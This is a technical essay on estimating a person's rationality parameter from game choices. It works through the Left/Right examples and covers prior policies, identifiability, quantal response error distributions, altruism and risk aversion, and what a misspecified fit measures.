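The formula has a peculiarity that matters in games with simultaneous moves. For positive β′, Q(a) equals the highest value that any policy σ of the other player achieves in the trade-off

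Σ_b σ(b) Q(a,b) − (1/β′) KL(σ‖ρ′)

This is the same balance between payoff and departure from habit that produced the choice rule, but the best σ is different for each a. With β′ = 2, the formula has the partner go Right 98% of the time when the human goes Right, and Left 88% of the time when the human goes Left. A partner who can't see the human's move can respond only to the human's overall 73% rate of going Right. With the same β′ and a uniform prior policy, it goes Right 92% of the time whatever the human does in that round. The value gap is then 1.75, and the estimate of β is 0.57 instead of 1.05.

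Ortega and Lee note that economists call a quantity like the one in this formula a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that a risk-sensitive person would accept in place of a gamble. For small β′ it is roughly the average payoff plus β′/2 times the variance of the payoff. On this alternative reading, the partner still tosses a coin, and β′ is the human's taste for risk. The estimate of 18 in the first row could therefore come from either a cautious human with an indifferent partner or a human who expects a hostile one. The formula also allows the other player only two aims, to raise the human's payoff or to lower it, and in many games the other player has neither aim.

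### What a negative estimate means

A negative β can result from the prior policies the analyst assumes, as well as from opposed aims, which is how Grau-Moya and colleagues interpret it. In the tables above, a human who hopes to meet the partner at Right gets an estimate of −2.49 when the analyst thinks the partner goes Left 80% of the time. The same human gets −0.78 when the analyst assumes the partner is equally likely to go Left or Right and overstates the human's habit of going Right.

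A machine would play badly if it used the estimate of −2.49 in the formula above to compute its own action values, with a uniform prior policy for the human. It would value Right at 0.28 and Left at 0.25, so it would have little reason to prefer Right. Against someone who goes Right 73% of the time, Right actually earns 1.46, more than five times the 0.27 that Left earns.

Finding out which explanation is correct requires a different kind of round, such as one in which the human sees that the partner has already gone Right. Right is then worth 2 and Left is worth 0, and nobody has to assume anything about the partner. A human with β = 1.99 and a uniform prior policy would go Right 98% of the time, and one with β = −2.49 would do so less than 1% of the time.

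### A prior policy that explains everything

It may seem safer to estimate the human's prior policy along with β than to assume it. If the prior policy can be different in every state, this doesn't work. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any β at all. The prior policy

ρ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(−β Q(s,a))

then reproduces π exactly. For the human who goes Right 73% of the time, β = 5 fits with a prior probability of Right of 18%, and β = −5 fits with one of 97%. The likelihood is the same for every β. Ortega and Lee make the general point that for any policy someone can construct an objective that makes it optimal, so the word "optimal" has meaning only relative to an objective.

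β can be estimated again if the prior policy is the same in several states with different value gaps. Suppose the human also plays 100 rounds in which the payoff for both going Right is 4, against an opponent who still tosses a coin, and goes Right in 88 of them. The log-odds of Right rise from 0.995 to 1.99 as the value gap rises from 0.5 to 1.5. β is the slope between these two points, which is 1.0, and the prior probability of Right is 62%. The standard error of β is 0.38, about twice what it would be if the analyst had known the prior policy.

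This still assumes that the human expects the partner to choose by coin flip. The same two frequencies, 73% and 88%, also fit a human with a uniform prior policy who expects the partner to go Right 99% of the time in both kinds of round, and the estimate of β is then 0.50. So even with two kinds of round, a habit of going Right and a belief that the partner goes Right can produce the same frequencies, and the two explanations give estimates of β that differ by a factor of two.

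A more direct method is to measure the prior policy in rounds where every outcome pays the same. If a round pays 1 whatever either player does, the value gap is zero under any assumption about the partner, so the human's choices depend only on the prior policy. In the example just given, the human would go Right in 62% of such rounds under the first explanation and 50% under the second. If the human went Right in 60 out of 100 of them, the estimate from the original record would be 1.18, with a standard error of 0.61. The standard error would be 0.45 if the analyst assumed a prior policy, but that figure leaves out the uncertainty about the policy. The method assumes that people keep the same habits when nothing is at stake, which may not be true of bored players.

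*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a general framework for deciding what to assume and what to fit. It divides what produces a person's behaviour into a normative part, which the analyst fixes, and a descriptive part, which the analyst infers. When an analyst estimates β in a known game, the rewards and prior policies belong to the normative part and β to the descriptive part.

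One simulation shows what happens when the part of the model held fixed is wrong. Two artificial doctors both diagnose a disease after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would wait for three. One overreacts to each test result, and the other interprets the results correctly but needs less evidence to make a diagnosis. When the analyst assumes that both are perfectly rational and infers only their rewards, both seem to count a wrong diagnosis as about 2.6 or 2.7 times as important as a correct one, although the true figure is 3.6. The analyst has mistaken two different biases for nearly the same preference. A wrong prior policy distorts the estimate of β in the same way.

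Jarrett and colleagues accept that the fitted numbers depend on such choices. They call the choices "specifications" and the result an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, meaning that they make no claim about what goes on in anyone's head. This position is reasonable for describing how doctors differ, but less so when a system will act on the number. They also leave open how far the data can determine the parameters.

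### The case for a uniform prior policy

Grau-Moya and colleagues assume uniform prior policies for both players and leave other priors to future work. They justify the opponent's uniform prior by saying it allows "enough flexibility to model various degrees of the opponent's performances".

Assuming a uniform prior policy is somewhat defensible when the goal is to make computer games evenly matched. With fixed action values, the fitted model matches the human's total payoff, so β summarises how well the person played, whether through judgement or a lucky habit. A game designer who wants a fair contest may not need to distinguish the two.

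The defence doesn't extend to prediction. The single parameter β can make the model play better or worse, but it can't make the model choose one action more often than another of equal value. In their version of Pong, a player chooses among nine actions that combine left, right or staying put with up, down or staying put. When the ball is far away, all nine are probably worth nearly the same, so the model gives each about 11% unless β is very large. A human would probably wait. This mismatch barely changes the estimate, because decisions between actions of nearly equal value carry little weight, but it makes the predictions poor.

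In other cases the prior policy makes the estimate itself less accurate. Their smaller test game has a grid of 30 cells and five actions, one of which is picking up an object that lies in a single cell. Under a uniform prior policy, a player who ignores payoffs tries to pick something up on one move in five on average, usually where there is nothing to pick up. Hardly any human would do that, even without thinking. Each wasted action that the human avoids still counts as evidence of a higher β, when it may only show that the human knows the rules.

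The fit also gives no sign when the assumed prior policy is wrong. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that if the opponent follows an arbitrary policy, the estimate settles on the β that brings the model as close as possible to that policy, even if the match is poor. The opponents in their estimation tests followed the model, so those tests couldn't show how a wrong prior policy affects the estimate.

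### Other sources for the prior policy

The prior policy can also be trained on recorded play by other people, as developers of programs for the board game Diplomacy have done. β then measures only the responsiveness to payoffs that this person adds, because other people also respond to payoffs and the prior policy already reflects that. If most people go Right 60% of the time, the population's β under a uniform prior policy is 0.81. A human who goes Right 73% of the time gets 1.99 under a uniform prior policy and 1.18 relative to the population, and the difference is the population's 0.81. An estimate of zero would mean that the person plays like everyone else, which may still be very well.

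Prior policies can also come from professional rules. Jarrett and colleagues suggest clinical guidelines as the prior policy for a doctor, but for simplicity they use uniform prior policies in their experiments, including for data on 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Those data, at six-month intervals, record whether the doctor ordered a brain scan. A uniform prior policy implies that a doctor who gave no thought to costs or benefits would order a scan half the time.

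The third candidate is the person's own average behaviour. It comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people don't know what rewards their actions will bring and must make an effort to find out. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, assume that the cost of finding out is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They prove that the best strategy then follows the choice rule with a prior policy, where β is 1 divided by the unit cost of information. The prior probability of each action is the probability that the person takes it, averaged over all the situations they expect to meet. The analyst can therefore take the prior policy from the person's recorded play instead of guessing it.

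In Left/Right, suppose that the partner tosses a coin, that 60% of rounds have the original rewards and 40% the swapped ones, and that the human has to make an effort to find out which kind of round it is. A human with β = 2 goes Right in 87% of the original rounds and 48% of the swapped ones, which averages 72%. If the analyst uses 72% as the prior probability of Right, the estimate is the correct β = 2 from either kind of round alone. With a uniform prior policy, the estimate is 3.9 from the original rounds alone and 0.15 from the swapped rounds alone. These two errors cancel if the analyst pools all the rounds, because the game is symmetrical, but there is no reason to expect that in general.

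Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, arrive at the same prior policy by asking which single prior policy would serve a player best across many situations, given a limit on how far the player can depart from it. They find that it is the player's average behaviour. They compute it by repeatedly applying the choice rule in every situation with the current prior policy, then replacing the prior policy with the average of the results. In the example, starting from 50%, the first pass gives 55%, and further passes approach 72%. Matějka and McKay show that the solution need not be unique, although Gottwald and Braun describe it as unique. For instance, when two actions have the same payoff in every situation, the player can divide the probability between them in any way.

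Under this theory, a uniform prior policy is correct when nothing distinguishes the actions before the person starts to investigate. This condition is hard to meet in a known game, because the human has usually read the same rules as the estimator. For example, anyone who has read the rules of Left/Right knows that Right has the larger reward. The theory also addresses the problem of near-duplicate actions, because a player who knows in advance that two actions have the same reward will not give them extra probability merely because there are two of them.

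This approach always gives an estimate of zero if every round is the same, because the average is then the behaviour itself. A rationally inattentive human who knew the payoffs would have nothing to find out and would go Right every time, so the theory can't explain the original 73 out of 100. The prior policy also changes with the mix of situations and the cost of information. At β = 2, a human who knows that more than 73% of rounds have the original rewards will always go Right without checking. An analyst who applies the old prior policy to the new mix will therefore get the predictions wrong.

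The prior policy can be measured in rounds where all actions pay the same, a method supported by one of Matějka and McKay's axioms. Under that axiom, when two actions lead to the same consequence, the ratio of their probabilities is the same whatever that consequence is, and in the model it equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. But the prior policy depends on what the human expects. If the experimenter announces that the next rounds all pay the same, those expectations change, and the prior policy may change with them. The equal-pay rounds therefore have to be mixed in with the others and look like them at first sight.

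The link to the choice rule also depends on how the theory measures the cost of information, as Matějka and McKay acknowledge. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other cost measures, inattentive behaviour can match any model in which people add random errors to the values of their options, not just the one with exponential probabilities.

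### What the human knows about the other player

The human chooses according to what they expect the AI system to do, even if the system computes the human's action values from its own policy. If the system goes Right 50% of the time but the human believes it goes Right 80% of the time, the human expects a value gap of 1.4 between their actions. The β that fits their 73% choice rate is then 0.71, whereas using the system's real policy gives a β of 1.99.

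A human's beliefs can also vary from round to round. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) asked players in two-player laboratory games what they expected their opponents to do. The stated beliefs were noisy, and players systematically violated the model's axioms. Noise in beliefs lowers the estimate even when the beliefs are right on average. Suppose a human with β = 4 expects the coin-tossing partner to go Right 30% of the time in half the rounds and 70% in the other half. They go Right in 69% of rounds overall, and an analyst who assumes a steady and correct belief estimates β at 1.64.

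When the partner is a person or an unfamiliar program, the analyst can replace ρ′ and β′ with the partner's recorded action frequencies, a shortcut that Bland and Turocy tried on matching pennies. If the partner went Right in 60 of the 100 rounds, the value gap is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.24. The analyst then doesn't have to guess ρ′ and β′, and avoids assuming that the partner went Left 80% of the time when it did not.

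The human may not have known these frequencies, because frequencies from the whole record include rounds that had not yet happened when the human made the early choices. An analyst can instead calculate them at each point from only the rounds played so far, which is closer to what the human could have known but leaves almost no data for the first choices. Frequencies are also imprecise, and small errors in them can change the estimate a lot. If the partner went Right in 40 of 100 rounds, the estimate is 4.97, but it would be 2.8 if the underlying rate were 45% and 20 if it were 35%.

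Some economists also estimate the human's belief about the other player. *Ignoring the rationality of others* fits two parameters to experimental data: the player's own rationality and the rationality that the player attributes to the opponent, which may be wrong. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer propose an equilibrium model in which players differ both in how strongly they respond to payoffs and in how responsive they believe others are. These models separate responsiveness from belief, which a single β combines, but they need more varied data. In Left/Right with only one kind of round, a human who goes Right 73% of the time might respond strongly to payoffs and think the partner is nearly random, or respond weakly and think the partner is reliable. Both explanations fit the record perfectly.

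## When the data cannot pin the parameter down

A parameter is identifiable when no two of its values predict the same data, so an unlimited record would determine it. Whether β is identifiable depends on what the analyst already knows. The easiest case is a known game with known prior policies and action values that do not change with β.

In that case, two values β₁ and β₂ predict the same choices in state s only if they give every pair of actions the same log-odds. The prior policy cancels from the comparison, which leaves

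(β₁ − β₂) [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] = 0

for every pair of actions a and b that the prior policy allows. If β₁ and β₂ differ, all those actions must have the same value. β is therefore identifiable when the human visits at least one state that offers actions of different value. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rely on the same condition when they fit the parameter to language models.

Even when the condition is met, a precise estimate of β may require more rounds than it is practical to record. In the running example, where the human went Right in 73 of 100 rounds against a coin-tossing partner, the value gap was 0.5 and the standard error of β was 0.45. With a gap of 0.01, the same precision would take about 200,000 rounds.

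Even when the payoffs in the rules differ, players can also settle into play that makes every action worth the same, and their choices then cannot determine β. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that in matching pennies with symmetric stakes, noisy players who favour better actions can be in equilibrium only if both choose evenly at random. Both actions then have equal value, so every β from zero upwards predicts an even split. When Q depends on β, the choices may not determine β even if the action values differ. In the two-step decision described earlier, β = 0 and β = 2.2 both fitted the first choices exactly.

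### Estimates without a common unit

The choice rule contains β and the payoffs only as a product, so β depends on the unit of payoff, and estimates from different games are hard to compare. The people who chose gates in the study by Roth and colleagues had a β of 0.54 per point, and the human in Left/Right has a β of 1.99 per unit of reward. Nobody can say which is more rational without knowing how many points one unit of reward is worth.

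Pechon-Elkins and Chun also report a unitless version, which is the estimate multiplied by the average difference in value between the best and worst actions over the decisions faced. For Left/Right it is 1.99 × 0.5, or about 1.0, whatever the unit. But it also depends on how easy the decisions are. If the partner went Right 90% of the time, the value gap would be 1.7, and the same human would score 3.4.

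### Payoffs that are not what the human wants

Suppose that the human also cares about what the partner earns. Let g be the gap in the human's own payoff between two actions, h the gap in the other player's payoff, and w the weight the human gives to the other player. With a uniform prior policy,

log-odds = β (g + w h)

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses this kind of weight, which it takes from psychology. At w = 0, the person ignores the other player's payoff. At w = 1, the person values both payoffs equally, and at w = −1, the person values a loss to the other player as much as an equal gain of their own.

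In Left/Right, both players receive the same rewards, so both gaps are 0.5. The observed log-odds are almost exactly 1, and many combinations fit them:

| Weight on the partner's payoff (w) | β that fits log-odds of 1 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 |

A selfish human with β = 2 and a fully altruistic one with β = 1 make the same choices at the same rates. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a situation in which the two players' interests differ. Suppose the human also faces a choice with a gap of 0.5 for themselves and −0.5 for the partner. The selfish human still chooses the personally better action 73% of the time, while the altruist is indifferent and chooses each action half the time. If L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds in the two situations, then β = L₁ + L₂ and w = (L₁ − L₂)/(L₁ + L₂).

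More rounds of a game in which the players always share the same payoffs cannot provide this contrast, because h always equals g and the choices determine only β(1 + w). In a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, h equals −g and the choices determine only β(1 − w). Villin and Dimitrakakis mention a chess player who deliberately holds back. An analyst who assumed that this player wanted only to win would mistake kindness for a lack of skill. The analyst's predictions would still hold for further games with the same conflict of interest, because they depend only on the product β(1 − w). They would fail if the same person joined a game with different incentives.

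Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Against the coin-tosser, Right pays 2 half the time and Left pays 1 half the time. Suppose the human values a payoff at its square root, so that 2 is worth only about 1.41 times as much as 1. The gap between the expected values of Right and Left shrinks from 0.5 to 0.21, and the estimate of β rises from 1.99 to 4.80. The data fit a risk-neutral human who makes many errors as well as a risk-averse one who makes fewer. A choice between a certain 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing would distinguish them, because the risk-neutral human would split evenly and the risk-averse one would take the certain 1 about 80% of the time. The standard analysis assumes risk neutrality, and whether the model fits at all can depend on that assumption. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) cites an experiment on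 matching pennies with unequal stakes whose data contradicted the usual model until the analysts added a parameter for risk aversion.

In games with several moves, the weight a person gives to later payoffs matters too. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone with a gym membership who can exercise or go home. Exercising gives a payoff of −16 now and 30 one step later, while going home gives 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, which here means giving a payoff t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Exercising is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. If the person goes home 73% of the time, their β is about 1. An analyst who gave all payoffs equal weight would count exercising as better by 14 and estimate β at −0.07.

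### Games with unknown payoffs

So far the analyst has known the payoffs in the rules, if not the human's attitude to them. If the payoffs themselves are unknown, the problem of units becomes more serious. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players share one unknown temperature τ, which is 1/β. Each payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the actions, and the weights θ are unknown. Taking the log-odds of each player's choices gives a set of linear equations,

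X θ = τ y

where y lists the observed log-odds and the analyst builds X from the features and the observed frequencies. If some θ and τ solve the equations, so do kθ and kτ for any positive k. A careful player with little at stake therefore looks exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake.

Virk and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is a known constant, normally 1. They prove that the equilibrium then determines both θ and τ if and only if the columns of X are linearly independent, so that no feature is a linear combination of the others, and the players are not choosing uniformly at random. They estimate the ratio θ/τ by ordinary least squares, then use the assumed length to separate θ from τ. The errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of observations.

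Suppose the rewards in Left/Right are unknown, and the human goes Right 73% of the time against the coin-tosser and 92% of the time against a partner who goes Right three times in four. From the log-odds of these two rates, β times the reward for matching on Right is 3.98, and β times the reward for matching on Left is 1.99. The reward for matching on Right is therefore twice the reward for matching on Left. If the reward vector is assumed to have length 1, the rewards are 0.89 and 0.45, and β is 4.45. If it is assumed to have length √5, they are 2 and 1, and β is 1.99. Both sets of values predict the same choices, so the data determine the ratio of the rewards but not the length of the vector or β.

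Virk and colleagues show that assuming the wrong length for the vector of payoff weights multiplies the estimated temperature by the ratio of the assumed length to the true one, but doesn't affect the relative sizes of the weights. The estimates may therefore be enough for an analyst who wants to know what players care about. Estimating β also requires outside information, such as the size of the prize, to support the assumed length, because otherwise the scale of the estimate comes only from that assumption.

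### Recovering rewards at a given temperature

Knowing β does not make rewards fully identifiable in a game with several states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for a single decision-maker who follows the softmax rule with a uniform prior policy and expects to keep following it. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight on the next step relative to the present one, and let T(s′|s,a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Then a reward function f explains the policy π at a given β exactly when, for some function v,

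f(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, and the analyst can choose it freely. A person who often walks towards a door may enjoy walking or may want to be in the next room, and these explanations correspond to different choices of v. Counting the unknowns also shows this freedom. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n values undetermined, one for each state.

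Cao and colleagues also prove that the rewards can be identified up to a constant if the analyst observes the same person under two different discount factors, or in environments whose transitions differ enough. Either change alters how much the future contributes to each action, so the analyst can separate immediate rewards from later ones.

The formula shows which mistakes about payoffs do not affect the estimate of β in a known game. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that a player gains 5 points on entering a room and loses them again on leaving, with no discounting. This mistake changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the value gaps and the estimate of β stay the same. If the analyst leaves out the loss on leaving, the gaps change and the estimate is wrong.

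A wrong β is a milder problem for someone who wants the rewards. If the true parameter is β and the analyst uses β′, all the compatible rewards are multiplied by β/β′. For example, assuming 1 when the truth is 2 doubles every reward, which does not change which policy earns the most. The error would matter if a machine added one person's inferred rewards to another's, because it would give too much weight to the person whose β it had underestimated.

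*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this analysis to rewards that depend on both the action and the state reached, and finds additional structure in the ambiguity. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the conclusions about rewards become faulty. Skalse and Abate prove that when the analyst must also allow for unusual discounting, behaviour generally contains too little information about the rewards to identify the best policy.

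### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann made a more general argument in 2018 about learning both a person's goals and how they pursue them from the same behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they proved several impossibility results, including that degenerate explanations always remain, even for a learner that prefers the simplest combination of goals and behaviour.

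Such explanations are easy to construct for Left/Right. The human may want the rewards and have β = 1.99. They may instead want to avoid the rewards and have β = −1.99, which means systematically choosing what they like least. Or they may want nothing and go Right 73% of the time out of habit. All three explanations give every recorded choice the same probability. The first two also agree in any other game, provided the second reverses the signs of the payoffs there too, because β times payoff is the same in both. Preferring simpler explanations does not help much, since two extra minus signs add almost no complexity.

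Knowing the game answers part of this argument. If the human is playing for the rewards in the rules, the second explanation is false, and both the sign and the scale of β are meaningful. The third remains possible unless the analyst restricts the prior policy, because an unrestricted one can reproduce any behaviour. But the analyst must assume that the human is playing for those rewards. This assumption is reasonable for paid volunteers who can convert points into money, and weak for someone playing with a child or trying out moves for fun. For such a person, β still summarises how well the choices served the listed payoffs, but it does not measure how well the person can pursue a goal. A machine would need this second measure to decide whether to defer to them.

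### An unknown error distribution

The logit rule assumes that errors in judging values follow a Gumbel distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that, without an assumption this specific, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any set of choice probabilities in any finite game in which each player moves once, as long as none of the probabilities is zero. The errors need to average zero for each action, and they can be either independent or identically distributed across actions. The model therefore loses its testable content if the analyst drops just one of the two assumptions, independence or identical distribution.

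Goeree and colleagues explain the result with a choice between two options, and the same construction works in Left/Right. Right is worth 1 and Left is worth 0.5. Suppose the human always judges Right correctly, but overestimates Left by 1 in 90% of rounds and underestimates it by 9 in the rest. The error in Left averages zero, yet the human chooses Left in 90% of rounds because it then seems to be worth 1.5.

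Even if the errors have the same distribution for both actions, the human can choose the worse action more often if the errors are linked. Suppose the error in Right is spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the error in Left equals the error in Right plus 1, minus 10 if the result is above 5. The error in Left is also spread evenly between −5 and 5, but it is larger by 1 nine times in ten. That is enough to overcome the value gap, so the human again goes Left in 90% of rounds. If the analyst permits errors as strange as these, the worse action can be chosen more often at any value of β, and the observed frequencies do not show how well the person judges values.

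Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in one game means little unless the assumed error distribution rules out many choice frequencies. They do not regard this as a refutation of quantal response. How much the logit rule excludes depends on the game. With three actions and known action values, a single β has to fit two free probabilities, which can be a strong restriction. With two actions and one value gap, as in Left/Right, a suitable non-negative β can fit any rate of Right from 50% to just below 100%. The estimate of β then only re-expresses the observed frequency, so the good fit is no evidence for the model.

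Having three actions does not always help. Haile and colleagues discuss a game from the original experiments in which one of each player's three actions can lose 15 units. Noisy players almost never use that action once β is above a low threshold. The model can then fit nearly any split between the other two actions, as long as the Nash equilibrium action is played at least as often as the other one.

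Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* in reply to an early version of this result. Instead of choosing an error distribution, they place four conditions on the choice probabilities:

- every action has a positive probability;
- the probabilities change smoothly with the action values;
- an action becomes more likely when its own value rises and the others stay the same;
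- an action with a higher value is more likely than one with a lower value.

The last condition excludes the constructions above, in which players chose the worse action more often. To show that the conditions restrict which choice rates are possible, Goeree and colleagues apply them to matching pennies with one payoff raised from 1 to 9. The player who can win 9, called Row, should then choose Up at least half the time whenever the opponent chooses Left more than one time in six. The opponent should choose Left no more than half the time if Row chooses Up more than half the time. Only one sixth of all possible combinations of choice rates meet both requirements. The conditions also imply that Row chooses Up more often as the payoff for it rises, while in the Nash equilibrium Row's choice rate stays the same.

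The fourth condition always holds if the errors are interchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when the actions swap labels. Less contrived errors can violate it. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the errors are normally distributed with a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. The person hardly ever chooses the middle option but chooses the worst one about a quarter of the time. (The paper gives about half, which would need a larger variance.) Something similar could happen in a game if a player knows two moves well and has never tried the third. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

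The reply makes quantal response testable again, but it does not identify β. Suppose that in the game with the payoff of 9, Row chooses Up 60% of the time and the opponent chooses Left 30% of the time. With logit errors, β is 0.25 for Row and 2.1 for the opponent. With normal errors, scaled so that the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 1 when β is 1, β is 0.16 for Row and 1.3 for the opponent. Both distributions fit the choices perfectly. The comparison between the players is more stable, since the opponent's β is a little over eight times Row's in both cases.

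The choice of error distribution also affects predictions. For the human who goes Right 73% of the time at a gap of 0.5, the predicted rate at a gap of 1.5 is 95% with logit errors, 97% with normal errors, and 100% if the difference between the two errors is spread evenly over an interval.

A larger disagreement arises if errors grow with the payoffs. Goeree and colleagues observe that a mistake of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. For positive payoffs, they describe a rule Luce derived, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its value raised to a fixed power. An exponent of 1.43 fits the 73 rounds of Left/Right as well as β = 1.99 does. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 leaves the power rule's prediction at 73%, because it depends only on the ratio of the values, but raises the logit rule's prediction to more than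 99.9%.

### Records that separate the explanations

We now have at least five explanations for the human's 73%, and they lead to different predictions for new kinds of round. In the table, the altruist has w = 1, the risk-averse human values payoffs at their square root, and the human with a habit has a 62% prior probability of Right, as in one of the earlier examples. Unless the column heading indicates otherwise, the partner tosses a coin and both players receive the original rewards.

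| Explanation | Partner goes Right one time in three | Partner's own rewards swapped | Both going Right pays 4 | All rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, β = 1.99 | 50% | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Altruistic, β = 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Risk-averse, β = 4.80 | 28% | 73% | 92% | 96% |
| Errors grow with payoffs | 50% | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Habit of going Right, β = 0.99 | 62% | 73% | 88% | 99.6% |

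No two rows are the same, but no single column separates all five explanations. Raising the reward for both going Right is a poor way to detect risk aversion, because telling 92% from 95% reliably would take several hundred rounds. It also can't distinguish a habit from errors that grow with payoffs, since both predict 88%. Changing the partner's behaviour separates those two with far fewer rounds.

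These comparisons assume that the same β applies in every column. If the analyst fits a separate β to each kind of round, each new data set adds an unknown, and most of the contrast disappears. Haile and colleagues report that studies of quantal response usually refit the parameter whenever the payoffs change.

An analyst can also test quantal response across several games without choosing an error distribution, by assuming only that the distribution stays the same in all of them. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, derive a condition for this case. For two games with the same actions, action values Q and Q′, and choice probabilities π and π′, it is

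Σₐ [Q′(a) − Q(a)] [π′(a) − π(a)] ≥ 0

Roughly, the probabilities must move in the same direction as the values. With two actions, this means that the person chooses an action at least as often when its advantage grows. With more actions and more than two games, a similar inequality must hold around every cycle of games. If the human in Left/Right moved from 73% to 60% when the payoff for both going Right became 4, no positive β and no fixed error distribution could explain it. A record that satisfies the condition is consistent with some error distribution but doesn't determine β.

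Removing actions provides another test. If errors do not depend on which actions are available, a person should choose each remaining action at least as often after one is removed. Haile and colleagues count nine such restrictions for a player observed with three actions and then with each pair of them. In a game, however, the other player may respond to the removal, which would change the action values. An AI system that is the other player can avoid this by keeping its policy fixed.

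Changing the human's partners helps when the rewards are partly unknown. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every player in two sufficiently different groups can identify their personal rewards up to a constant, even when their level of altruism is unknown. One extra player can be enough, since three people can form three different pairs. The proof takes β as known and assumes that the players know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis later infer β using a prior distribution, but this cannot remove the ambiguity between β and the scale of the rewards.

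In a known game, an AI partner can create much of the necessary variation itself. If it goes Right with probability q in Left/Right, the human's value gap is 3q − 1, so the system can set the gap anywhere from −1 to 2 without changing the rewards. This works only if the human knows that the partner's behaviour has changed. Varying q also lowers the score. A partner that goes Right one time in three earns an average of 0.67 a round whatever the human does, compared with the 1.46 it could earn by always going Right.

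## What the estimate measures when people err systematically

People's mistakes often have patterns that no single β reproduces. A person may play well except in one kind of position, or stop paying attention now and then. The model is then misspecified, but the fit still produces an estimate of β.

### The limit of a misspecified fit

Let p(a|s) be the human's actual choice probabilities and d(s) the share of recorded decisions that fall in state s. As the record grows, the average log-likelihood per decision approaches

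Σₛ d(s) Σₐ p(a|s) log π(a|s)

where π depends on β and p does not. Maximising this is the same as minimising

D(β) = Σₛ d(s) KL(p‖π)

with the KL divergence taken separately in each state. The estimate therefore approaches the β whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, averaged over the states in proportion to how often the human faced them. If the human follows the choice rule, D falls to zero at the true β. Otherwise it stays above zero however long the record is. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, traces this theory to work by Huber in 1967 and White in 1982.

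With Q fixed, setting the derivative of D to zero gives

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ p(a|s) Q(s,a) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

This is the same match between observed and expected value as in a finite record, and the derivation does not assume that the human follows the model.

Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, reached the same number while looking for a measure of any strategy's rationality. He requires that a player who follows the choice rule with some β have rationality β, and that the choice rule be the most random (highest-entropy) strategy with that rationality. The β whose choice rule is closest to the player's strategy in KL divergence meets both requirements. Wolpert proves that this is also the β at which the choice rule would earn the player's actual expected payoff. He works with costs instead of payoffs, which reverses the signs, and assumes a uniform prior policy.

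*A Predictive Theory of Games* (Wolpert, 2018) defines "how smart" a player is in a given environment by their expected payoff. If the actions differ in value, every strategy that earns at least as much as random play has the same expected payoff as exactly one β from zero to infinity. The definition does not specify how the player reasons, including how far they think through what others expect of them.

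The estimate thus summarizes performance. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2, and a person always picks the middle one. They earn 1 on average, the same as someone choosing at random, so their estimated β is 0. The model then predicts that they will pick each action a third of the time, even though their choice is completely predictable.

Wolpert also mentions a measure that uses only the order of the payoffs, based on the fraction of possible strategies that would earn more than the player's own. For a human who goes Right in 73% of rounds when Right is better, that fraction is 27%, however large the value gap. The measure avoids the problem of payoff units, but it gives no prediction of how behaviour changes with the stakes.

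### Different people with the same estimate

In the running example, Right is better by 0.5 against a coin-tossing partner, and a human who goes Right 73% of the time gets an estimate of 1.99. Suppose the screen shows the game in two layouts, equally often. In the first layout, the human always goes Right. In the second, they confuse the buttons and go Right only 46% of the time. The overall rate is still 73%, so the estimate is still 1.99.

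The model predicts 73% in both layouts, which is too low for the first, where the human's choice is completely reliable, and too high for the second, where it is slightly worse than a coin toss. Separate fits would give rationality parameters of infinity and −0.32. A machine that relied on the pooled estimate to decide whether to defer to this human would misjudge the human's reliability in both layouts.

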